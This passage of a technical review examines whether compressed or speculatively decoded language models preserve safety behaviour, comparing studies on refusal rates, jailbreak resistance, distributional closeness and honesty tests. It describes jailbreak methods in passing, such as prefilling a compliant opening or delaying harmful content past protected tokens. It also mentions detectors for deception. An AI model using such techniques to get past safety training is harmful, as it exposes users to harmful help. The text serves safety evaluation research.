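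A second pair, from Meta's Llama 3 family, did worse than the proof allows. Zhang and colleagues report how much of the original model's advantage in score over the draft model each system keeps. On the jailbreak prompts, this pair kept 91%, which works out to resisting about 84% of attacks, compared with 91.5% for the original alone. They used greedy decoding, under which the exact rule should produce the same text as the original. The difference must therefore come from something the proof does not cover, such as numerical noise, a software fault, or inconsistent scoring by the language model that judged the responses. The proof applies to a running system only if that system implements the algorithm correctly.

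This is difficult to check from outside when the system samples its responses. Daliri and colleagues point out that changing the draft model changes the sampled text, even if the operator fixes the random seed, the number that determines all the random draws. The distribution of responses stays the same, but an auditor can't rerun the original model with that seed and expect the same response.

They propose a version in which the text depends only on the original and the seed. For every token t in the vocabulary, the seed supplies a random number u(t) between 0 and 1. The original chooses the token with the smallest value of −ln u(t) / p(t), which selects each token with exactly its probability under p. The draft guesses with the same random numbers but uses q in place of p, so the two choices usually agree. The software keeps the drafted tokens up to the first disagreement and then uses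 the original's choice. In the three-token example, the choices agree 78.3% of the time instead of 80%, which lowers the tokens per pass for g = 4 from 3.36 to 3.25. But an auditor with the seed and the original's weights could regenerate any logged response, apart from numerical noise.

### What relaxed acceptance rules give up

Operators who want more speed can accept tokens that the exact rule would reject. Yin and colleagues prove that they can't do this for free. Among all rules that accept a drafted token with some probability and otherwise replace it, no rule that keeps the output at p rejects fewer tokens on average than the exact one. Checking several drafts at once can reduce rejections without changing the output, but with a single draft, fewer rejections mean a different distribution. For one token, if a rule accepts every drafted token at least as readily as the exact rule does,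 then

chance of rejection + smallest possible deviation from p = TV(p, q),

where the deviation is also a total variation. In the example, the two must add up to 0.2. The exact rule rejects 20% of drafted tokens and deviates by nothing. A rule that never rejects gives the draft's own distribution, which deviates by 0.2.

Zhang and colleagues derive a formula for the output of any such rule. If the rule accepts token t with probability α(t) and otherwise draws a replacement from a distribution R, the next token has the distribution

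r(t) = q(t) α(t) + (1 − ᾱ) R(t),

where ᾱ is the average chance of acceptance over the draft's tokens. Write α\* and R\* for the acceptance probabilities and replacement distribution of the exact rule. Then

TV(r, p) ≤ Σ q(t) |α(t) − α\*(t)| + (1 − ᾱ) TV(R, R\*).

The first term is the error from accepting the wrong tokens, and the second is the error from replacing them wrongly.

One of the rules they test adds a constant ε to the ratio and accepts with probability min(1, p/q + ε). With ε = 0.2, the chance of accepting "Sure" in the example rises from 0.5 to 0.7. Overall acceptance rises from 0.8 to 0.88, and tokens per pass rise 17%, from 3.36 to 3.94. The output becomes (0.62, 0.28, 0.10), which makes "Sure" 40% more likely. The replacements still come from R\*, so the second term is zero, and the first is 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08, which is exactly how far the output has moved.

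This rule is much worse for rare tokens. If the original model gives a token a probability of one in a million and the draft model gives it 0.4, the software accepts it about a fifth of the time. The token then appears in about 8% of outputs, 80,000 times as often as it should.

Leviathan and colleagues describe a relaxed rule without this problem. It multiplies q by a number l between 0 and 1 before comparing it with p, so no token's probability can exceed p/l. With l = 0.5, a one-in-a-million token can rise to at most two in a million. On the translation task, this raised the speedup from 2.5 to 3.1 times. The rule limits how many times more likely a rare harmful token can become, which a small total variation distance does not. However, the factors multiply over a response, so if each of ten tokens doubles in probability, that ten-token sequence becomes 1,024 times as likely.

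Zhang and colleagues tested six relaxed rules at a range of settings. The Qwen pair's resistance to jailbreaks averaged about 74%, compared with 89.5% for the original model, while accuracy on math problems fell only from 93% to about 90%. An operator who checked only the math score would have noticed little change. The damage also varied between model families. The MARS rule, for example, retained 99% of the gap between draft and original on jailbreak prompts for the Qwen pair but 82% for the Llama pair.

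They trace much of the damage to the opening tokens, where the relaxed rules deviate most from the original and a single token has the most influence on whether the response is safe. Their remedy, SecureSD, applies the exact rule to the first L tokens and a relaxed rule to the rest. For the Qwen pair, setting L = 1 raised the average share of the gap retained on jailbreak prompts by 27 percentage points. For the Llama pair, L = 1 raised it by only 4 points, but L = 4 raised it by 32.

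Zhang and colleagues also attacked SecureSD with instructions designed to delay the bad behavior until after the protected opening. With L = 12, the Qwen pair resisted 60.5% of these attacks, compared with 62.5% for the original and 41.5% for the relaxed rules without the remedy. This is good evidence that SecureSD helps, but the method doesn't guarantee that the important tokens come early. Zhang and colleagues suggest choosing L by measuring its effects on a small sample, so any safety claim again depends on the prompts and the judge.

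Common serving programs, including vLLM, support relaxed acceptance rules as well as the exact one, so a service can use speculative decoding without preserving the original model's output distribution. A certificate would have to state the acceptance rule and the distribution used to replace rejected tokens.

### Storing the same weights in fewer bits

Lossless weight coding works like a zip file: decompression returns every bit of the original. It saves space because the usual number formats use more bits than the weights need. In BF16, a common 16-bit format, one bit holds a weight's sign, eight hold an exponent that sets its rough size as a power of two, and seven hold the remaining digits. Eight bits allow 256 different exponents, but most weights in a trained model have similar sizes, so a few exponents account for nearly all of them.

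Entropy coding gives common values short codes and rare values long ones. If only four exponents occurred, in ½, ¼, ⅛ and ⅛ of the weights, the codes 0, 10, 110 and 111 would tell them apart using 1.75 bits on average instead of 8. Real weights use more exponents, but Helcig and colleagues report that ZipNN, an entropy coding method, reduces the average from 16 bits per weight to about 11. If the sign and the remaining digits still take eight bits, the exponents take about three.

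ZipNN decodes the weights before the model runs, so it saves disk space and download time but not working memory. DFloat11 also uses variable-length codes for BF16 weights, but decompresses them on the graphics processor while the model runs, so the model fits into less memory. ECF8 applies entropy coding to weights in FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format, and saves up to 26.9% of memory. Its guarantee of exact preservation starts from the FP8 weights, so it doesn't cover any earlier rounding from 16 bits.

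Lossless compression restores a model's weights exactly. Because the weights and the prefix determine the next-token distribution, the restored model gives the same distribution as the original after every prefix, including prefixes that no tester has tried. An auditor can confirm that the weights match by decompressing the file and comparing it with the original bit by bit, without running any prompts. The model's internal activations are also the same, so if a developer has built a monitor to detect signs of deception in them, it works on the restored model as it did before.

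Lossless storage saves a modest amount of memory, and Helcig and colleagues add that fast decoding requires specialized software. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes in BF16, about 96 at 11 bits per weight, and 35 at 4 bits. A graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory can hold the 4-bit copy but not the BF16 original or the lossless 11-bit copy.

### Devices that hold only the compressed copy

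People often compress a model because they can't store or run the original, and speculative decoding requires them to do both. It also requires more arithmetic. With g = 4 and an acceptance rate of 0.8, the original scores five positions for every 3.36 tokens the system keeps, which is about 49% more work per token, not counting the draft model's work. Leviathan and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not help where there is no computing power to spare. A laptop or phone that holds only a 4-bit copy cannot check its tokens against the original, so the proof does not apply to its output.

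A connected device, such as a phone, could draft tokens with the compressed model and send them to a server, which would check them with the original. Every token the user sees would then have gone through the exact rule. Under the standard method, the device would have to send its whole next-token distribution along with the drafted tokens, because the server needs it to compute replacements. Daliri and colleagues' method uses shared random numbers and requires only the tokens. Both methods still require someone to run the original, and the user can no longer work offline or keep prompts on the device.

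For an offline device, supporters of exact preservation can only reply that the compressed copy is a different model and that its developer should test it as one. Being unable to get a guarantee is no reason to assume the copy is safe. Still, this reply doesn't show that exactness is necessary. A bound on the likelihood ratio of complete responses, such as a factor of two, would carry over most of what a developer wants from the safety evidence, even though the two models' output distributions differ. But neither quantization nor pruning comes with such a bound.

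## The case for statistical closeness

A developer who can't preserve a model's behavior exactly on a phone can still measure, before release, how far the compressed copy's next-token distributions are from the original's. Supporters of statistical closeness argue that if the two are practically indistinguishable, the copy needs no separate safety argument. A refusal is a sequence of tokens like any other text, so if every token keeps almost the same probability, the copy cannot refuse much less often, lie much more often, or change in some way that nobody thought to test. The developer doesn't need a judge to read responses or a list of behaviors to protect, and the measurement takes one pass of each model over some text.

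Users already see some variation in a model's responses, because operators usually sample them. Helcig and colleagues report that an uncompressed model's benchmark scores vary by about 1% from run to run, and ask how few bits a compressed copy needs to stay within that range.

### Task-lossless and distribution-lossless compression

Helcig and colleagues define two standards. A copy is task-lossless if its benchmark scores stay within the original's sampling variation, which in practice means keeping at least 99% of the original's average score. It is distribution-lossless if its next-token distributions are practically indistinguishable from the original's. They measure this with the expected acceptance rate, or EAR. With q standing once more for the compressed model,

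EAR = (1/N) Σᵢ Σₖ min(pᵢ(k), qᵢ(k)),

where i runs over N positions in a sample of text, and k runs over the ten tokens with the highest probability under the original at that position. The inner sum is the acceptance probability from speculative decoding, without the tokens outside the top ten. An EAR of 0.99 means that if the two models' random draws were matched as well as possible, they would pick the same token 99% of the time. That is the threshold for distribution-lossless compression, although the target in the experiments ranged from 0.985 to 0.99 depending on the model.

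To meet these standards, Helcig and colleagues give each group of layers its own bit width, from 2 to 8. Their method, SLQ, measures how much the output changes when each group is compressed to each width, then searches for the smallest average width that meets the target. In the distribution-lossless copy of Qwen3-8B, the layers that compute attention keys and values mostly get 8 bits, and the less sensitive feed-forward layers get 4 or 5.

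| Model | Bits per weight, task-lossless | Bits per weight, distribution-lossless |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 4.72 | 5.70 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.59 | 4.98 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 3.30 | 5.19 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 3.59 | 6.55 |

The 3.30 bits per weight for Qwen3.5-27B is an average over the compressed layers only. Other layers stay at 16 bits, so the average for the whole model is higher.

Meeting the stricter standard requires about one to three extra bits per weight. A copy can meet the looser standard and still fall well short of the stricter one. A 4-bit copy of Llama-3.3-70B, made with the QTIP method, kept 99.9% of the original's average score but had an EAR of only 0.954.

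The extra bits can preserve behavior that benchmark scores don't measure. Qwen3-8B writes out its reasoning before it answers, and Helcig and colleagues counted the reasoning tokens on 1,319 school math problems. The task-lossless copy was as accurate as the original but wrote 2.2% more reasoning tokens, while the distribution-lossless copy's average was within one token of the original's. The compression method did not explicitly target reasoning length. Supporters of statistical closeness would expect a similar result for refusals, though this one covers only one behavior in one model.

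The placement of the rounding grid also affects how many bits a compressed copy needs to stay close to the original. A symmetric grid is centered on zero, so for weights between −0.8 and 1.2 it has to run from −1.2 to 1.2. Its steps are 1.2 times as wide as those of a grid fitted to the actual range, and the variance of the rounding error is 1.2², or 1.44, times as large. On Llama-3.1-8B, a copy with fitted grids reached an EAR of 0.99 at 5.5 bits, while one with symmetric grids needed 7. At a uniform 4 bits, the symmetric grid changed the most probable token more often than the fitted grid did, and up to three times as often at positions where the original was most confident, which may well include the first word of a refusal.

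### Flips and KL as measures of fidelity

Dutta and colleagues first proposed evaluating compressed language models with both KL divergence and flips, which are test answers that change from correct to incorrect or vice versa. Across six quantization schemes and seven tasks, accuracy stayed within 2% of the original's, while as many as 13.6% of answers flipped. Flips and KL divergence rose together, with a rank correlation of 0.981 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

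Accuracy holds steady because the flips from right to wrong and from wrong to right nearly cancel. Models tend to have a smaller gap between their top two options when they are wrong, so a small disturbance changes wrong answers more easily. In one 4-bit copy of Llama-2-70B, 5.0% of the correct answers changed and 13.2% of the incorrect ones did, and some of those incorrect answers became correct. The damage was easier to see in open-ended conversation, where GPT-4, acting as judge, gave the original 7.43 out of 10 and six compressed copies between 6.80 and 7.23. Dutta and colleagues still call flips "only a warning" that behavior differs, since a flip may do no visible harm in a given use.

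KL has an awkward property for this purpose: it has no upper limit, and a few very improbable tokens can dominate it. Qamar, Sparrenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy is Not Enough*, therefore use total variation (TV) and the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the KL from each distribution to their midpoint:

JSD(p, q) = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m), with m = (p + q)/2.

With logarithms to base 2, this measure ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap. Both measures were computed over the full vocabulary for five models on four benchmarks, with each model tested at 16 bits and at five levels of compression.

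Two 4-bit copies of Llama-3.1-8B took up nearly the same memory and scored 32.2% and 32.1% on MMLU, but their total variation distances (TV) from the original were 0.055 and 0.221. The closer copy kept sensitive layers at higher precision. Some small models gave the same answer to every question in a benchmark, both at 16 bits and after compression. No answers flipped, so only a distributional measure could detect a change.

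Qamar and colleagues calculate TV from one next-token distribution per prompt but count flips by comparing complete answer options, so the two measures can differ widely. On a test of physical common sense, a 4-bit copy of Teuken-7B had a TV of 0.56 but flipped only 4.84% of its answers.

### How total variation becomes changed tokens

A developer who reads that a copy has a TV of 0.02, or a KL of 0.01 nats, may want to know how many of the copy's choices differ from the original's. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, measured this on 802 altered copies of 19 open models with 1 to 72 billion weights. The alterations were of nine kinds, including quantization, pruning, removal of whole layers, rounding of the KV cache and random noise. The text came from five collections: school math, exam questions, a mixture of school math with exam questions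 translated into Portuguese, and two sets based on Wikipedia. Each copy scored the same text as its original under teacher forcing. Felicio averaged TV and forward KL over all positions and calculated the share of positions where the most probable token changed. These changes are token flips, whereas Dutta and colleagues count answer flips.

The median copy had 1.05 flips per unit of TV, and 95% of the copies fell between 0.89 and 1.29. So an average TV of 0.02 means that the top token changes at about 2% of positions, whichever method made the copy.

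A simplified case shows why the ratio is close to one. Suppose that only two tokens compete at each position, and that the leader's probability is spread evenly between 0.5 and 1. Compression moves 0.02 of probability from one token to the other, in either direction equally often, so TV is 0.02. A flip requires a leader between 0.50 and 0.52 and a shift against it. Four percent of positions have such a leader, and half of their shifts go against it, which gives flips at 2% of positions. (The example ignores leaders so close to 1 that they can't gain another 0.02.)

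In real text, the top two tokens are close in probability more often than in this case, which raises the number of flips per unit of TV. Tokens other than the top two also gain and lose probability, which lowers that number. Felicio found that the two effects largely cancel. Adding random noise to the original model's token scores, before they are converted to probabilities, reproduced the ratio of flips to TV for each model and text collection with a median error of about 3%.

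The mathematical guarantee is much weaker. If the top token changes, TV at that position must be at least half the gap between the original's two highest probabilities. Felicio uses this fact to derive an upper limit on the flip rate, but the copies' flip rates were typically only 16% of that limit. The ratio near one is therefore an observation about ordinary compression, and it may not hold for a copy that someone altered on purpose.

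Felicio also registered predictions before collecting new data. On Python code, the ratio was between 0.98 and 1.05 for all eight models tested. On three models from outside the original study, the ratio stayed between 0.89 and 1.29 for 37 of the 38 copies that were made with real quantization software or came from public releases. But on code, it fell to about 0.91 for one of the three, Mistral-Nemo.

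### Why KL figures from different texts don't compare

Flips grow roughly as the square root of KL. The number of close token choices that a small shift in probability can reverse grows in proportion to the shift, but KL grows with the square of a small shift because it is at a minimum of zero when the distributions match and positive on either side. For example, if p gives two tokens probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40, and q gives them 0.59 and 0.41, TV is 0.01 and KL is about 0.0002 nats. Doubling the shift, to 0.58 and 0.42, doubles TV to 0.02 but quadruples KL to about 0.0008 nats.

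A percentage drop in KL therefore corresponds to a smaller percentage drop in flips. Felicio compared 4-bit versions of Google's Gemma 3 models that developers had trained to tolerate rounding with versions rounded after ordinary training. The special training cut KL to 29–57% of its former value, but cut flips only to 55–77%.

The ratio between the share of positions where the top token changes and √KL also varies, from 0.13 to 0.57 across models and texts. A KL of 0.01 nats could therefore mean that the top token changes at 1.3% of positions or at 5.7%. Within a single model, changing only the text changed the ratio by a factor of 1.6 to 2.6.

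Most of this variation arises because reports average KL over tokens before anyone takes the square root. Suppose one copy has a KL of 0.01 at every position of a text. A second copy, on another text, has a KL of 0.04 at a quarter of the positions and zero at the rest. Both report an average of 0.01. The square root is 0.1 at every position for the first copy, but for the second it is 0.2 at a quarter of them, which averages to 0.05. The first copy therefore flips about twice as many tokens. Felicio splits the conversion into three factors:

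flips / √(mean KL) = (flips / mean TV) × (mean TV / mean √KL) × (mean √KL / √(mean KL)).

The first two are nearly constant. The third is 1 when every token has the same KL divergence, and it shrinks as the divergence concentrates on fewer tokens. It was 0.38 on school math, where most tokens are almost certain and the divergence comes from a few, and 0.75 on ordinary Wikipedia text. It accounts for 70% of the variation in the conversion.

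Bounding the measure doesn't solve this problem. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is bounded, but it also grows with the square of a small shift, and its conversion factor varied 3.6-fold, nearly as much as KL's fourfold. The factor for total variation (TV) varied 1.33-fold.

KL still works for ranking copies of one model on one text. Among pairs of copies whose flip rates differed by at least 10%, the copy with more flips had the lower KL in only 0.2% of pairs. When the copies came from different models and texts, this happened in 10.8% of pairs, compared with 1.3% for TV.

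### A test on draft models

Speculative decoding gives a practical test of these measures, because under greedy decoding the software accepts a drafted token only if the two models' top tokens agree. Felicio paired ten original models with 43 draft models, of which 23 were compressed copies of the original and 20 were smaller models, and ran them on school math problems. TV predicted the flip rate with an average relative error of about 4%. Predictions from KL used a conversion factor taken from the original's other text and were off by 17% for the compressed copies and 44% for the smaller models.

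Felicio then ran two original models from the Qwen3 family in vLLM, with quantized and smaller models as drafts. TV measured on fixed text of the same kind predicted the share of drafted tokens that vLLM accepted, with average errors of 1.1% to 2.4%. Predictions from KL had errors of 2.5% to 5.1% on math and 18% to 22% on code. These results suggest that developers can use a teacher-forced measurement to predict how closely two models will agree in use, as long as the prompts resemble the measured text.

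### Averages over ordinary text

The main objection to statistical closeness is that these figures are all averages over ordinary text, and none measures safety behavior. Helcig and colleagues tested their copies on reasoning, general knowledge and instruction following. Felicio's texts include no set of harmful requests and no test of honesty. Qamar and colleagues state that their measures don't directly establish safety.

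The average TV can be low even if the copy's predictions on rare text have changed completely. If harmful requests and the replies to them make up less than 1% of the measured positions, a copy could have a TV of 1, the maximum, at every one of those positions and still average below 0.01. If the sample contains no harmful requests, changes in how the copy responds to them don't affect the average.

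Adding harmful requests to the sample has limited benefit because acceptance is averaged over all tokens. On the earlier prompt, the original refuses in 98% of responses and the copy in 95%, and the whole difference lies in the first token. In a refusal of 100 tokens, TV is 0.03 at the first position and zero at the other 99, so average acceptance is 0.9997. The copy passes the 0.99 threshold on this prompt even though it gives harmful help two and a half times as often as the original.

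The measures also don't show which tokens changed or how the changes affected accuracy. Felicio compared two pruned copies of the same 4-billion-weight model that had the same KL on school math and nearly the same flip rate. One lost 33.3 percentage points of accuracy on the problems, and the other gained 4.8.

Kaya's experiments suggest that refusal could behave the same way. Felicio found that when two tokens are nearly tied, compression pushes the model toward the second-ranked token about as often as away from it, much as random noise does. Yet in two of Kaya's models, the real rounding errors shifted compliance with harmful requests, while shuffled errors barely did on average. Both findings can be true, because a compressed copy may flip as many tokens as a noisy one while its flips on harmful requests mostly go in one direction.

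Kadadekar's copies refused less often even though their quality scores held steady. This is evidence against relying on the task-lossless standard, but weaker evidence against the distribution-lossless one, because a quality score is much less sensitive than EAR.

### What closeness everywhere would require

Supporters can reply that these failures all come from not measuring closeness in the right places, and that a copy close to the original on every request would be close on harmful ones too. Qamar and colleagues support this by proving that grouping outcomes into broader categories never increases TV or the Jensen–Shannon divergence. As noted earlier, closeness over complete responses therefore limits how much the rate of any kind of harm can change. The proof also covers a judge that makes random mistakes, as long as it applies the same rule to both models.

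The reply is correct, but closeness everywhere is a much stronger condition than an EAR of 0.99. The limit would have to hold at each position, since an average TV of 0.01 allows a TV of 0.5 at one position in fifty. It would have to hold after every prefix, including jailbreaks, replies whose opening the user has written, and odd texts that only the compressed copy would produce. It would also have to cover tokens outside the original's top ten, which might include the first word of a harmful answer, and be tight enough that small differences could not add up to a large one over a long response.

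A more modest reply is that closeness on ordinary text is good evidence of closeness elsewhere, because the same rounded weights process every prompt. Helcig and colleagues tested this on a small scale by running their distribution-lossless copy of Qwen3-8B, which had an EAR of 0.99 on the calibration text, over the original's greedy responses to 15 varied prompts. The top token differed at 1.9% of 6,531 positions, and they describe all the differences as minor and stylistic. At Felicio's usual ratio, 1.9% corresponds to an average TV of about 0.018, nearly twice the 0.01 implied by the EAR. The ratio may have been unusual on these prompts, or the copy may have been less close to the original on them than on the calibration text. So even for harmless questions, a figure measured on one text may not hold exactly for another.

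A developer could compute EAR on harmful requests and jailbreaks, and report the lowest value at any position as well as the average. This would take little compute and still need no judge. But the developer would have to decide which requests to include and how much change at the start of a refusal is acceptable. Justifying those decisions would require the kind of safety argument that statistical closeness was supposed to make unnecessary.

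## The case for preserving only named safety properties

A developer who has already chosen which harmful requests to test and how much the model's refusals may change could test those refusals directly, without measuring how close the compressed model is to the original. On this view, a certificate should list the behaviors that matter, state how much each may worsen, and allow everything else to change.

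Requiring a compressed model to match the original in full is too strict. Kaya's three 8-bit copies reworded most of their replies, but their rates of harmful replies changed by at most 1.2 percentage points, and none of the changes was statistically significant. A standard that required identical text would reject all three because of their wording.

Average closeness can also miss a change in safety behavior when it is measured on harmless replies. Kaya built a version of Llama-3.2-3B with half of the real 4-bit rounding error. Its predictions of harmless replies worsened by only 0.005 nats per token, which a perplexity check would probably miss, but its compliance with jailbreak prompts fell by 5.8 points. Counting compliant replies measures this change directly and requires only the models' replies, so an outsider without access to their probabilities can do it.

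### A refusal specification

A refusal specification needs a set of harmful requests, a set of harmless requests that resemble them, and an oracle. Kaya's judge labels each reply as complying, partly complying, not complying or incoherent, and the first two labels count as harmful. With p and q standing for the rates of the original and the copy, the limits might be

q(harmful) ≤ p(harmful) + 2 points, on each kind of harmful request,

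q(refusal) ≤ p(refusal) + 5 points, on the harmless requests,

q(incoherent) ≤ p(incoherent) + 1 point, on both.

The first limit applies to each kind of request separately because a copy can worsen on one and improve on another. When Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant reply, the 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B gave harmful replies to 24.2% of requests, compared with 18.0% for the original. On jailbreak prompts without a supplied opening, the copy complied 2.3 points less often than the original. The two changes average +1.95 points, so the copy would narrowly pass if the limit applied to the average. Languages need separate limits too. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto, 2026) reports that, in safety tests in English, Korean and Arabic, quantization did the most damage outside English.

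Kaya's 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B breaks the second limit. It refused plainly worded harmless requests about as often as the original did, but its refusal rate on harmless requests written like jailbreaks was 5.7 percentage points higher.

The third limit is most clearly needed after heavy pruning. In *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models*, Elluru, Singh and colleagues (2026) compressed LLaVA-v1.6-13B, a model that answers questions about images, and gave it 420 harmful requests. They pruned it with Sun and colleagues' method.

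| Version | Coherent refusals | Harmful replies | Incoherent replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 39.0% | 61.0% | 0% |
| 4-bit quantization | 33.9% | 64.2% | 1.9% |
| Half the weights pruned | 22.0% | 56.1% | 22.0% |

The pruned copy stays within the limit on harm because its rate of harmful replies fell by 4.9 points. But its refusals fell by nearly half, and more than a fifth of its replies made no sense. The quantized copy exceeds the limits on harm and incoherence.

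The result can depend heavily on the oracle. For Qwen2.5-3B with a supplied opening, Kaya's automated judge showed a rise of 6.2 points in harmful replies. Kaya's own labels, on a sample of the same replies, gave an estimated rise of 19.4 points, with a 95% interval from 6.0 to 33.4. Much of the disagreement was about replies cut off at 128 tokens. Kaya counted a reply as harmful if it had clearly begun to comply, while the judge tended to count it only if the harmful content itself appeared. A specification therefore has to include a maximum reply length and a rule for scoring unfinished replies.

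### An honesty specification

A tester can score a model's truthfulness by comparing its answers with the facts, but no answer key can show whether the model is honest, meaning that it says what it represents as true.

One way to specify honesty is to ask each question twice. The tester first asks it in several neutral wordings and, if the answers agree, takes the shared answer as the model's belief. The tester then asks again in a situation that gives the model a reason to say something else, such as a user who insists on a wrong answer. A contradiction is an answer that conflicts with the model's own belief. The specification then requires

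q(contradiction) ≤ p(contradiction) + 2 points,

where the tester compares each model with its own beliefs. A second limit would cover questions on which a model has no stable belief, and would prevent the copy from giving confident answers to them more often than the original does. The tester should also report how many questions fall into this group, since compression may make some beliefs unstable.

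Suppose the original model has correct beliefs on 80 of 100 questions and gives the correct answer under pressure on 76 of them. Copy A has lost ten of these beliefs, so it has 70 and gives 66 correct answers under pressure. Copy B keeps all 80 but also gives only 66 correct answers. Assume that all three models state their incorrect beliefs plainly. Both copies then score 66% for truthfulness, but copy A contradicts its own beliefs on four questions, as the original does, and copy B does so on 14.

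This test still relies on the model's answers to neutral questions, so a model that gives the same lie in every setting would pass. Reading the belief from the model's activations would be more direct, but a detector built for the original may not work on the compressed copy. Elluru and colleagues compared features in the image-processing parts of two models before and after pruning. At least 92% of the features appeared in both versions, but many had changed direction. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.10 in one model and 0.47 in the other. A detector based on the old direction could therefore indicate that a belief was lost when only its encoding had changed.

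A limit on truthfulness is still worth including, because a false answer can hurt a user whether the model lied or forgot.

### Copies that kept their quality and lost their refusals

Developers often check a compressed model's quality first and, if it holds up, test safety less thoroughly or not at all. Kadadekar tested this shortcut on 51 combinations of model and number format. The combinations cover six models from four families, each with about 1 to 7 billion weights, in GGUF files at seven levels of precision and in 4-bit AWQ and GPTQ copies.

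Each row was tested on 735 quality prompts, including summarization, coding, creative writing and exam questions. The quality scores were BERTScore, which compares the meaning of a response with that of a reference text, ROUGE-L, which compares their word sequences, and a coherence score. Another 468 prompts tested safety, covering harmful requests from the AdvBench collection, jailbreaks, truthfulness (TruthfulQA) and social stereotypes (BBQ). The main judge was Google's Gemma 3 12B.

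Kadadekar calls a row "hidden-danger" if its quality fell by no more than 2 points, or rose, while its refusal rate fell by at least 10. A "near-hidden-danger" row may lose up to 5 points of quality. Nine rows met the first definition and one met the second:

| Model | Format | Change in BERTScore (points) | Change in refusal rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | GPTQ | +8.49 | −68.18 |
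| Llama-3.2-1B | AWQ | +8.27 | −61.82 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.21 | −55.45 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | AWQ | −0.83 | −22.73 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GPTQ | 0.00 | −20.91 |
| Mistral-7B | AWQ | −1.46 | −15.91 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | GGUF Q3_K_S | +0.98 | −13.64 |
| Mistral-7B | GPTQ | −0.26 | −12.27 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GGUF Q2_K | +2.39 | −12.27 |
| Mistral-7B (near case) | GGUF Q2_K | −2.12 | −11.36 |

Seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ copies are on this list. None of the 22 compressed GGUF copies at the four highest-precision levels (Q8_0 to Q4_K_M) is on it, although one Q4_K_M copy failed Kadadekar's wider set of safety checks. Choosing a good format therefore lowers the risk, but the compressed model still needs to be tested.

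Kadadekar also computed the correlation between each quality score and each safety score within each model, for 36 pairs of scores. In every pair, the correlation was positive for at least one model and negative for at least one other. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because if each of the six models had a positive or negative correlation at random, a pair would split this way about 97% of the time (1 − 2/64). The result is consistent with quality and safety being unrelated, which is still enough to rule out quality as a substitute for safety tests. The compressed models in the table are stronger evidence, since a developer who relied on quality could have released any of them.

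A second judge, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, relabeled 11,470 of the responses. Its labels matched the first judge's on 89.9% of them, and each of the ten rows stayed in its original category. Agreement was 91.1% on AdvBench refusals but 73.8% on TruthfulQA, which suggests that a truthfulness limit would need a more reliable judge.

The losses depend on how one counts refusals. By the judge's labels, the largest change was 57 points for AWQ and 51 for GPTQ, somewhat less than in the table. Both judges are language models and may make the same mistakes. The study covers only single questions in English, under fixed decoding settings, and only models of up to about 7 billion weights. It doesn't include a formal equivalence test for each row.

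### Copies whose safety survived or improved

Other experiments found little or no damage. In *Silent Alarm*, Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026) gave six models 313 forbidden requests at 16, 8 and 4 bits. At 4 bits, the share of replies that an automated grader scored as harmful didn't rise for any model. It stayed at 2.2% for Gemma 2 9B and 4.8% for Qwen3-4B, and fell from 6.7% to 5.4% for Qwen3-8B and from 20.4% to 18.8% for Qwen3-1.7B.

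One of the six models was a version of Qwen3-4B whose makers had deliberately removed its refusals. The share of its replies that were harmful fell from 90.4% to 87.5% when its weights were rounded to 4 bits. Prosvirnin and colleagues suggest that the removal depended on a precise edit to the weights and that rounding partly erased that edit.

Kaya found that Q4_K_M, a 4-bit GGUF format, did not significantly change compliance in either of the two models where other 4-bit formats had shifted it. This fits Kadadekar's results for the same format. But the two studies disagree about AWQ and GPTQ copies of Llama-3.2-3B. Kadadekar's copies refused 21 to 23 points less often than the original. On jailbreak prompts, Kaya's AWQ copy complied about as often as the original, and the GPTQ copy complied 5.2 points less often. The studies used different prompts and quantization software, and either difference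 could explain the disagreement. A certificate should therefore identify the copy's exact file.

Al Hakim and colleagues review earlier studies with conflicting results, including one in which moderate quantization improved resistance to jailbreaks. They conclude that quantization "consistently degrades fairness and safety", but their fairness results are more mixed. Qwen2.5-7B improved under all five quantization methods on one combined measure of stereotyping and language ability. These results don't support a general rule about whether compression makes models less safe, so a developer has to test each compressed copy.

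### Whether the first few tokens decide a refusal

Testing would take much less work if a reply's opening determined whether the model refused. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) argues that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply. This would explain why supplying a compliant opening gets around refusal so easily. It would also let a developer compare only the first few next-token distributions of the original and compressed models.

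Some later results fit this account. Kaya's 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B complied with fewer jailbreak prompts than the original model, by 10.3 points, when the models wrote their own openings. When Kaya began every reply with "Sure, here is", the difference fell to 1.3 points and was not statistically significant, so compression had changed how the model began its replies more than how it continued them.

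With Qwen2.5-3B, by contrast, the copy gave harmful help more often than the original even when both continued from the same eight compliant tokens, so the difference must have arisen after the opening. Kaya also saw many replies from this copy that began like a refusal and then started to comply. In experiments with speculative decoding, Zhang and colleagues had likewise found that the number of opening tokens worth protecting varied between model families.

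An oracle that searches for standard refusal phrases can also misclassify replies because of how they open. Prosvirnin and colleagues studied Qwen3-SafeRL-4B, a model whose training rewarded both safety and helpfulness. It answers dangerous requests by calling them illegal and then offering an alternative. Phrase matching found no refusals, and the automated grader scored 34.5% of the replies as harmful. Prosvirnin and colleagues think the grader misclassified many of the alternatives as harmful instructions.

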